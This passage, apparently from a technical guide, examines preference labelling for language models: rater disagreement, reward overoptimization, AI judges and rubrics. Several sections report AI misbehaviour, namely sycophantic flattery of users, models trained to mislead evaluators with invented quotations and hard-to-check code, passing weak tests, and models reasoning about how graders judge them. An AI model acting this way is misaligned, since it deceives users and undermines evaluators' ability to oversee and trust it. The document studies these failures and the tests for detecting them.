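The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes, but the table only partly supports this. The last row counts errors in the AI's answers, such as false statements, which raters may have missed or weighed differently. If a rater misclicks on a pair where one answer is longer, length will look like a plausible cause of the disagreement, because the text can't reveal the misclick. The study shows that reasonable people could disagree about most of these pairs, but not that preferences caused these raters to disagree. *From Noise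 to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites the same study as showing that fewer than a quarter of disagreements are pure annotation errors, but the evidence can't establish that.

Asking people to explain their choices gives better evidence. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeh, Tao and colleagues compared Anthropic's labels with the preferences of eight strong reward models. They then had three annotators relabel 160 pairs, with "both good" and "both bad" as extra options, and describe their thinking.

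All eight reward models disagreed with the original label in 7% of Anthropic's data. Where most of the three annotators also rejected the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of cases to mislabelling. In one pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original worker preferred an answer that suggests asking the dog over one that recommends a bed and toys. Where the annotators disagreed among themselves, the researchers attributed only 2% of cases to mislabelling, 37% to different standards for what counts as good enough, 29% to different criteria and 28% to questions that depend on the user's tastes.

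The sample is small, but it suggests that a label nearly everyone else rejects is probably a mistake, while a pair that divides several careful people is probably unclear or a matter of taste. A developer who deletes every disputed pair would remove many reasonable differences of opinion and keep any mistakes on pairs that only one person labelled.

A label can also hide that both answers were acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether they would accept each of three answers to questions about life in Malaysia. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by most of the people who judged them. The researchers connect this to the country's different cultures and histories. However, participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have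 had at least two answers that most people accepted. The result shows that people often accept several answers, but not that they do so for cultural reasons.

### Weighting raters by reliability

Instead of removing raters, a developer can give some raters' labels more weight than others'. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) builds on a statistical method from 1979. The method starts with a guess at the true label for each pair, then estimates how often each rater chooses A, B or a tie for each true label. It uses these estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the results settle. A rater's reliability is the share of labels they get right, averaged across the three true labels (A, B and tie).

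The researchers drop pairs that the method labels as ties. They give the rest more weight in training when reliable raters agree. Suppose raters with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 choose A, and one with 0.5 chooses B. A then has 75% of the weighted vote. With the scaling constant set to 1, the pair gets a training weight of 0.59, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous pair. An evenly split pair still gets 0.5, so disputed pairs have less influence on training but still count.

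On MultiPref, the method classed 29% of pairs as ties, up from 12% when every rater counted equally. When used with direct preference optimization, the method raised a Llama model's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered a Qwen model's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most of the other scores rose, usually by a few points or less.

Some of the gain may have little to do with knowing which raters are reliable. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated all the labels listed first as one rater's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. The method still helped, perhaps because it dropped more of the disputed pairs.

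The method's main weakness is that it assumes each pair has one true label. If most raters like long answers, someone who carefully and consistently prefers short ones will look unreliable and lose influence. The method therefore suits accuracy, where most pairs have a right answer, much better than offensiveness or style. Even for accuracy, it can go wrong when most raters believe the same confidently stated mistake. Raters with few labels also received very low scores because there was too little data to judge them.

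### Telling carelessness, ambiguity and values apart

No single statistic can identify the cause of a disagreement, but the checks can narrow it down when a developer uses them together.

| Cause | How it usually shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Careless worker | Misses check items, answers too fast, or reverses choices on easy pairs about any subject | Remove the worker's labels and have someone else redo the pairs |
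| Unclear instructions | Workers repeat their own choices, but their reasons show that they understood the criterion differently | Rewrite the instructions and relabel the affected pairs |
| Unclear prompt | Workers assume different things about what the user wanted | Add the missing context, or drop the pair |
| Close call | Careful workers reverse their own choices on this pair | Record a tie or a weak preference |
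| Different values | Workers understand the question in the same way, repeat their choices and still disagree after discussion | Keep every label and decide openly how the model should act |

Suppose a user wants help turning down a family invitation. Answer A suggests telling the truth kindly, and answer B offers a believable excuse about work. Five raters split three to two. If one of them fails the check items, the developer should replace that label before interpreting the split. If another was asked which answer is more honest but chose B only because it was shorter, the developer should clarify the instructions. If the others understand the question and still disagree about whether a white lie is acceptable, more training won't make them agree, and the developer shouldn't use it to try.

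Showing a rater the same pair twice won't reveal unclear instructions. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, but will be answering a different question from everyone else. The developer has to ask a few raters what they thought the question meant. Rewriting the instructions and giving the same disputed pairs to new raters is also a good test. If agreement rises sharply, the wording was probably the problem, though agreement would also rise if the new instructions told raters which answer to prefer.

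Raters who disagree because of their values should also disagree on similar pairs. A rater who objects to white lies in the family example should object to them in a job application too. If the objections are inconsistent, the rater may have been reacting to the wording. If they are consistent and more common in some groups than others, as with men's and women's ratings of toxicity, a majority label would hide a disagreement that the developer needs to know about.

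A developer can usually find the most common cause of disagreement by reading 50 disputed pairs along with the raters' reasons. Later users of the data can do the same only if the developer publishes each rater's labels with an anonymous identifier, the time taken and the order of the answers. HelpSteer2's individual labels are public but have no rater identifiers, so users can't tell whether two odd choices came from the same person.

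## What happens when a model is trained on flawed labels

Suppose a user states a false belief. One answer politely agrees, another corrects it, and raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. That is a small bias, but training can turn it into a large one. A reward model that fits these labels gives the agreeing answer a lead of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. Training then multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), where β sets the penalty for drifting away from the old model. If the old model gave the two answers equally often, the new model agrees with the user this often:

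| β | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

The labels are the same in every row. Developers may still want a small β because it also strengthens behaviors that raters are right to reward, such as following instructions.

A bias towards agreeable answers can spread to prompts that no rater saw. A reward model learns to predict raters' choices from the text, and agreement is often easier to recognise there than truth. If raters tend to choose answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to reward agreement on any prompt. Training then samples many answers from the language model and shifts it towards the more agreeable ones, including some that are more agreeable than any the raters compared.

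Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. Under light training, this happens if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under heavier training, the top-scoring answers matter more than the average, so a few very persuasive agreeing answers can be enough to cause it. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. With β at 0.1, a model that started out agreeing with the false belief 1% of the time would end up agreeing 7% of the time, not 88%.

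Raters can favour agreement in most pairs without teaching the model to agree more. Suppose the agreeing answer gets 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where that answer is absurd. It wins 54% of all votes. But its average lead in score is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10 = −0.09, so light training would make the model agree less.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first answer. They used the reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several answers, adding more candidates increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. A developer can therefore run this test on a reward model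 before training with it.

### How far a developer can push

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how hard a developer can optimise against a reward model before answers get worse. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model replaced the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

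Their simplest method was best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The gold score followed this formula:

gold score = d(a − b × d)

Here d is the distance between the picked answers and the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the average of ln(new probability / old probability), and the training penalty uses that same average. The constant a reflects the early benefit of optimising, and b reflects how quickly the proxy's mistakes reduce that benefit. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(a − b × ln d).

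With invented constants of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n gives these results:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers. Answers picked from 60,000 are worse than those picked from ten, although the proxy rates them much higher.

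Larger reward models and more labels both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models barely beat chance. Using four times as many labels improved results, but training on the same labels four times did not. The popular penalty for drifting from the old model worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the old model, the answers were no better with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

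The gold model stands in for raters' judgments, which can be wrong. The curve therefore shows the damage from a reward model that imitates raters imperfectly. If most raters prefer answers that are confident but wrong, a reward model that imitates them perfectly will also score those answers higher, and the gold score can keep rising while accuracy falls.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

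Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the number of labels affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

best possible gain ∝ √(smaller of ln M and K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the distance the developer allows, which is d² in the notation above. If labels are the limit, increasing them from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the best possible gain by only about 12%. The allowed distance should grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels, so a developer who doubles the labels has little reason to train much harder.

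The researchers tested this rule with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It fitted far better than one in which gains grow in proportion to the number of labels, and the pattern held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. A rule using ln M without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. Nobody has yet tested the rule with human labels or a full training run. The added noise was random, so the result may not hold when most raters share a bias.

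### Better answers and answers that are harder to fault

A model can win more approval by making fewer mistakes or by making its mistakes harder to find. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are wrong, and raters approve every correct answer and 40% of the wrong ones. An invented example shows two ways to raise approval from 76% to 85%:

| | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that raters approve | Total approval | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
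|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 76% | 21% |
| Fewer mistakes | 25% | 40% | 85% | 12% |
| Better-hidden mistakes | 40% | 62.5% | 85% | 29% |

Both changes earn the same reward. Training takes whichever is easier, and on hard questions that may be hiding the mistakes.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers recruited through Upwork then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

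The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other with a reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

None of the three models became much more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

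| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, readers did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so neither group had put in less effort.

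After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence. In one case, it defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a reader cited those statistics as a reason to agree. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one option but ended up supporting the other, which made its arguments easy to reject. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

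The training setup behind these results had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the story. The language model received only the opening, and GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer. In their reruns, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. Because the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, it could improve mainly by becoming more persuasive.

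When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only the reading task with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. The programming setup also cut off about a third of the problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code.

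Wen and colleagues' human results still show that people under time pressure can find a model's wrong answers more convincing after training, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model. The study's faults do suggest when to worry. A crowd worker with three minutes and no time to check sources is in much the same position as a reward model that hasn't been given the story, and can only reward answers that sound right.

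### Do raters teach flattery?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user instead of giving a needed correction or qualification. A common explanation is that raters like agreement and models learn to provide it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence. It used GPT-4 to compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the chance that raters preferred an answer. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of their preference. But no feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

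The same researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers compared an answer that agreed with the user to one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The workers could not look anything up, and the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The experiment therefore shows that workers can prefer a very persuasive false answer to a correction, but it doesn't show that this happens often in ordinary labelling.

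The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored answers that agreed with a user's misconception higher than bare corrections 95% of the time, probably in large part because the corrections lacked detail. When the corrections included an explanation, the agreeing answers scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions and less often on the rest.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n selection made one model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work because the user liked it. Some sycophancy was present before that training began, so human preferences could not have been its only source.

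#### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

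Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. It has since promised to add such tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when other results are good.

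This is strong evidence that a model can please users in a trial and still be worse for them, but it is weaker evidence about crowd workers' comparisons because the clicks came from users judging single answers to their own questions. OpenAI also has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

#### What preference data reward

Many users' claims are true, so studies that count all agreement as sycophancy exaggerate the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, addresses this by judging whether each claim deserved agreement. An AI grader labelled users' claims with categories such as valid, invalid and contested, then rated each answer on a scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. In two checks, its verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched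 human judgments about 92% and 93% of the time.

The researchers graded 41,783 instances from three data sets. They include HH-RLHF, which is Anthropic's 2022 data, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries. The last column leaves out ties.

| Data set | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable answer wins, without ties |
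|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these gaps weak, and the gaps are evidence against the idea that raters generally choose flattery. In all three data sets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. But a 59% win rate is higher than the 55% in this section's opening example, and hard training could amplify it. The overall gap can't show whether that would be harmful, because agreeing with a correct user is usually good.

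The gaps for particular kinds of claim are more useful:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On invalid moral claims, such as a user's weak excuse for treating a friend badly, arena voters strongly favoured the more agreeable answer (+23.4). Crowd workers in HH-RLHF favoured it only slightly, and Community Alignment's annotators leaned towards the less agreeable one (−2.3). Some of these results may rest on little more than 100 pairs, in which case −2.3 would be indistinguishable from zero, but +23.4 is less likely to be due to chance.

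As with harmful content, one plausible reason is that arena voters wrote the prompts, so they are the people being flattered or corrected. Shapira and colleagues independently conjecture that labels from the person who wrote the prompt will produce more sycophantic models. The data sets also differ in their prompts, instructions and raters, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. A developer could test it by having people who did not write the prompts rate the answers in arena conversations.

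Raters reward flattery only in some cases, depending on who they are, what they are judging and how they are instructed. But even harmless labels can contribute to flattery in a model. When a data set is full of valid claims, raters have good reason to prefer answers that agree with them, but a reward model trained on those labels may learn to favor agreement in general, even with false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the labels to test it.

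Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, they ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage. When the models had only learned to imitate example answers, their scores were already at least 92% as high as after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Example answers therefore need checking for sycophancy as much as preference labels do. But the study measured the effect of each developer's whole preference stage, so it can't isolate the effect of crowd workers' labels.

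The evidence is less clear for models that have only learned to predict text. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that such models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, while every model with further training gave in. Yang and colleagues found that models gave in at high rates even before further training. Models at that stage often fail to follow a conversation, so the result may depend heavily on how researchers prompt them and which replies they count.

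Checking whether preference labels favor agreement with users can miss a source of sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes preference data in which chosen and rejected answers agreed with users about equally. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen just 10.6% of the time. Models trained on the data still became more sycophantic, apparently because many pairs each contained a faint signal favoring sycophancy. Developers therefore need to test the trained model as well as the data.

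### Warning signs and tests

The clearest warning sign is that the reward keeps rising while independently checked accuracy does not. Developers can see this only if, throughout training, they test saved copies of the model on questions with known answers.

| Warning sign | Test |
|---|---|
| Reward rises but accuracy stays flat or falls | Score each saved copy on questions with known answers |
| Reward rises much faster than people's preference for the answers | Collect fresh comparisons between the new model and the old one |
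| Raters approve more wrong answers | Mix known wrong answers into their work and track how many they accept |
| Quick verdicts are more favourable than careful ones | Have specialists recheck a sample with sources and no time limit |
| Answers change to match the user's opinion | Ask the same question with no opinion, a correct one and a wrong one |
| One letter, phrase or format takes over | Count how often each appears and compare with the old model |
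| Users like an update but expert testers are uneasy | Delay release and build a test for whatever bothers the testers |

Fresh comparisons can show that the reward model has stopped predicting raters' choices, but they can't expose a mistake the raters share, so the accuracy tests need answers from a more reliable source. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of about 70%, the margin of error is roughly three percentage points, so a small dip between two copies may be due to chance.

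In the test with wrong answers, the developer should use new wrong answers from each copy of the model. A fixed set would measure changes in the raters but miss changes in how hard the model's mistakes are to spot. Two hundred answers per copy would be enough to detect a rise like the 24-point one in Wen and colleagues' reading task, but not a rise of five points.

The opinion test should include users who are right. A model that never changes its answer would pass a test containing only wrong suggestions, but would be useless to someone who had spotted a real error. The developer should also run the test before preference training, since some of the sycophancy may come from earlier stages.

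Best-of-n selection can test a reward model with little compute before reinforcement learning begins. The developer has the current model write 64 answers to each test question, uses the reward model to pick the best from sets of 1, 4, 16 and 64, and checks the accuracy of the picks. If accuracy falls as the sets get larger, the reward model needs better labels before the developer trains against it. If accuracy holds up, the reward model may still fail in training, because reinforcement learning can find answers that the current model would almost never write.

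Reading a model's internal activity cannot yet replace these tests. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had identified planted faults in code almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on errors that arose from the training they ran.

If a test fails, the developer can go back to the last good copy, correct the labels and collect new ones for the answers that the reward model overrated. Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to keep such agreement from rising above its starting level. They have not tested this version in training. The penalty requires software that recognises agreement reliably, and a model may learn to agree in ways the software misses.

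Tests can also become less reliable with repeated use. If a developer compares 50 copies of a model on the same questions and releases the one with the highest score, that score will be slightly too high because the model was chosen for doing well on those questions. Keeping a second set of questions for a single check before release avoids this.

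## Choosing between crowd raters, experts and AI judges

Developers need to choose a judge for each criterion separately. A crowd worker with three minutes can usually tell whether an explanation of DNA replication is confusing but not whether it is true, while a biologist can check the facts but may not notice what would confuse a beginner.

The choice depends partly on how personal the judgment is. Kraus and Kroll use a 1999 classification that sorts labelling tasks by subjectivity. The least subjective tasks involve features that anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document. Tasks in the middle involve patterns that guidelines can define, though reasonable people will still disagree about some cases. The most subjective tasks require judgments that draw on a person's background and beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist.

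A developer can use software for tasks such as counting names, but only people can report what offends them. For most questions about whether an answer is accurate or gives dangerous help, the developer can choose between experts, crowd workers with AI help, and AI judges.

### Trained experts

In expert rating, the developer recruits people qualified in the subject, gives them sources and enough time, and has at least two of them label a sample independently. These raters then discuss their disagreements and rewrite any unclear rules.

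Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) used expert annotation to build *ReFACT*, a test of whether AI models notice scientific errors. They took well-rated answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum, and had a language model make them false by reversing a claim or swapping a term, for example changing "your DNA" to "your RNA". Annotators compared each altered answer with the original and kept it only if it was coherent, contradicted the scientific consensus and had its error marked precisely. In the final batch of 400, 58% of the reversals and 57% of the swaps passed. The finished set has 1,001 pairs.

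Three annotators checked the same 100 altered answers and agreed about 73% of the time. If each accepted 57% of the answers, chance would produce 51% agreement, so agreement corrected for chance is about 0.44. That is close to the 0.43 for experts comparing long research reports. Some of the disagreements may have been about coherence or where the error began, but expert ratings still need a second opinion.

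Experts are also expensive. If an expert charges $100 an hour and takes 12 minutes per pair, $10,000 buys 500 expert labels, or about 3,300 crowd labels at the ELOQUENT project's rate of $3 each. Under Aouad and colleagues' proposed rule, the larger set would raise the best possible gain from training by only about 14% if the labels were equally good, which favours experts wherever crowd workers are often wrong. But Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so 500 labels are probably too few to train on alone. Experts' time is better spent deciding the correct answers to check items, writing the rules and judging the pairs that crowd workers skip.

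### Crowd workers with AI critiques

An AI critic can do some of the searching that crowd workers skip. It reads each answer, quotes any passage that looks wrong and gives its evidence. The worker checks the objections before choosing an answer. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, workers gained from an AI's quotes but tended to repeat its mistaken verdicts, which is a reason to emphasise the evidence.

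A critic can also object to the wrong part of an answer. In another part of the ReFACT study, models received only altered answers, so there was always an error to find. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, marked the right passage for 66% of the reversed claims and 47% of the swapped terms. When the researchers showed it which term was wrong, it restored the original term 28% of the time, although they counted correct synonyms as failures. Across the nine models tested, about 91% of the wrong marks didn't overlap with the real error. Many were on prominent scientific terms unrelated to the error.

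Suppose 30% of answers contain an error, and the critic flags 80% of those and 30% of the correct ones. It then flags 45% of all answers, and nearly half of the flagged answers are correct. Of the answers it doesn't flag, 11% contain an error that the worker now has less reason to look for.

Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so its exact rates are out of date. A developer can measure a new critic the same way, by planting errors in answers known to be correct, then counting how many errors the critic finds and how many correct passages it criticises. Workers also need some false critiques among their check items, because a worker who accepts all of them adds nothing to the critic's own judgment.

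### AI judges with written principles

An AI judge can replace the worker. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write a list of principles, such as choosing the answer that is less likely to help someone commit a crime. A model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and the developers train it on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of new answers using the same principles, and its choices replace human labels about harm.

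Each judgment costs very little, so a developer can have every pair judged in both orders. But as with any written policy, someone has to decide whose values the principles express, and Kraus and Kroll point out that the method doesn't settle this.

Early AI judges had many of the same biases as people. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 16 models compare one another's answers to 50 questions. They looked for six biases, including favouring an answer because of its position or length, or because the judge had written it. They also gave the judges a made-up statistic, that 85% of people preferred one of the answers, to see whether they would follow the majority. About 40% of comparisons showed signs of bias.

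The AI judges also ranked the models differently from six crowd workers. The rankings overlapped by 44% on average, on a measure that gives most weight to the top places. Many of the judges were small models, so this average shows little about how a good judge would do. A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. The prompts asked for a general comparison without a detailed list of principles.

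#### When comparing makes an AI judge worse

In the ReFACT tests, comparing answers mostly made AI judges worse, though it usually helps people. The researchers asked each model whether a single answer contained an error, then showed it the original and altered answers together and asked which was wrong. They report accuracy and F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of errors a judge catches with the share of its error reports that are correct.

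| Judge | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, two answers | F1, one answer | F1, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 59% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 50% | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71% | 56% | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65% | 71% | 0.63 | 0.48 |

F1 fell for eight of the nine models and accuracy for six. This is surprising, because seeing both answers should help. Suppose a judge forms a noisy impression of how true each answer is, and true answers score d higher on average, measured in units of the noise. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

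accuracy on one answer = Φ(d/2)

accuracy on two answers = Φ(d/√2)

An accuracy of 67% on single answers implies that d is 0.88, and a judge that simply compared its separate assessments of two answers would then be right 73% of the time. GPT-4o was right only 60% of the time, so it must have judged pairs some other way. The researchers suggest that models rely on shallow comparisons or favor answers that read smoothly.

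The F1 scores should be treated with some caution. Gemma-3-12B has an accuracy of 71% and an F1 of 0.48 on pairs, but if half the answers were true and half false, that accuracy would give an F1 of at least 0.59. The researchers may have calculated F1 on unbalanced data, or handled invalid replies differently in the two tasks. GPT-4o's fall in accuracy from 67% to 60% is therefore better evidence than its larger fall in F1.

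To compare answers for accuracy, a developer can have an AI judge check each one separately, list its errors, and then choose the answer with fewer or less serious ones. Newer judges may not need this step, but testing it against side-by-side comparison on a few hundred pairs with planted errors would show whether they do. Written principles won't solve the problem, because telling a judge to prefer the accurate answer doesn't give it the knowledge of a subject, such as biology, that it needs to recognize errors.

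### Rubrics

A rubric replaces a general question with a list of specific requirements for one prompt. For the question about roast chicken, an expert might require the answer to give a temperature of at least 74°C, recommend a thermometer and say to measure it in the thickest part. An AI judge or a crowd worker can check these without knowing anything about food safety. The expert writes the list once, and the developer can use it on thousands of answers.

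In most rubric systems, the judge scores each answer separately and the higher total wins. Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026), in *CriterAlign*, tested a different procedure on BigCodeReward, a collection of people's choices between two programs written for the same request. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the request, both programs and any output or screenshots, then writes criteria for that case.
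2. A judge compares the programs on each criterion and answers A, B, tie or not enough evidence.
3. When the result is a tie, the model can split that criterion into as many as two narrower ones, and the judge tries again.
4. The judge repeats each comparison with the programs in the opposite order, and the system discards verdicts that change.
5. A final judge reads the remaining verdicts and chooses A, B or a tie.

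The researchers also gave the models written guidance on what people tend to care about. They produced it by having a language model search a fifth of the human choices for patterns in an AI judge's mistakes.

The judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, matched people's choices 60.4% of the time when asked a single overall question. The full procedure raised this to 66.3%, removing about 15% of the mismatches. Existing rubric systems that scored each program separately did worse than the single question.

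The two studies asked for different things, which is why this result seems to contradict the ReFACT result. A judge can check an answer for scientific errors without seeing the other answer, but which of two web pages people will prefer depends on both, and a judge that scores each page alone can easily miss the difference that decides it. It therefore makes sense to check answers separately for accuracy and compare them directly for preference.

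The procedure still depends on human labels for both its guidance and its test. If the people who chose between the programs cared too much about appearance, the guidance would have the same bias. A language model guessed the reasons for their choices, so the reasons in the guidance may be wrong. Judging ten criteria in both orders takes 20 verdicts, compared with one for a single overall question.

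The main weakness of any rubric is what it leaves out. An answer that met all three chicken requirements would earn full reward in training even if it also recommended rinsing the raw bird, which spreads bacteria. Every rubric needs an open item for serious faults it doesn't list, and someone has to read a sample of the top-scoring answers to look for such faults.

### Automatic checks

Software can check some answers without a human or AI judge. It can run a program against tests, check the final answer to an arithmetic problem against the correct one, or verify each step of a formal proof. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers use the result directly as the reward, without preference labels or a reward model. Each check costs almost nothing once someone has written the tests.

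However, the software has to measure the right thing. Wang and colleagues considered two ways of marking models' corrections to scientific errors. Exact match accepts only the original term, so it would reject "deoxyribonucleic acid" if the original was "DNA", although they mean the same thing. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning, but it gave scores above 0.85 to plausible corrections that were factually wrong. The researchers chose exact match because they would rather underestimate a model's ability than reward false answers.

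Tests for programs can also be too weak. Suppose a faulty program has a 20% chance of failing any one test, and the tests are independent. It passes two tests 64% of the time, ten tests 11% of the time and 20 tests 1% of the time. In training, faulty programs will pass more often than this, because training reinforces the ones that pass. This is why two easy tests were a poor reward in Wen and colleagues' programming task.

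Models can also learn about the check. In its June 2026 system card (a safety report published with a new model), Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being graded increased during training and varied between sets of coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about how a grader will judge, reward or monitor an answer. Such reasoning isn't necessarily cheating, but it makes it easier for a model to find a gap in the tests. Developers need to keep some tests out of training and read a sample of the answers that pass.

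Verifiable rewards cover only part of what users ask for. Software can confirm that a program runs, but not that the explanation of the program is clear or that a letter of condolence is good.

### What developers still use human preferences for

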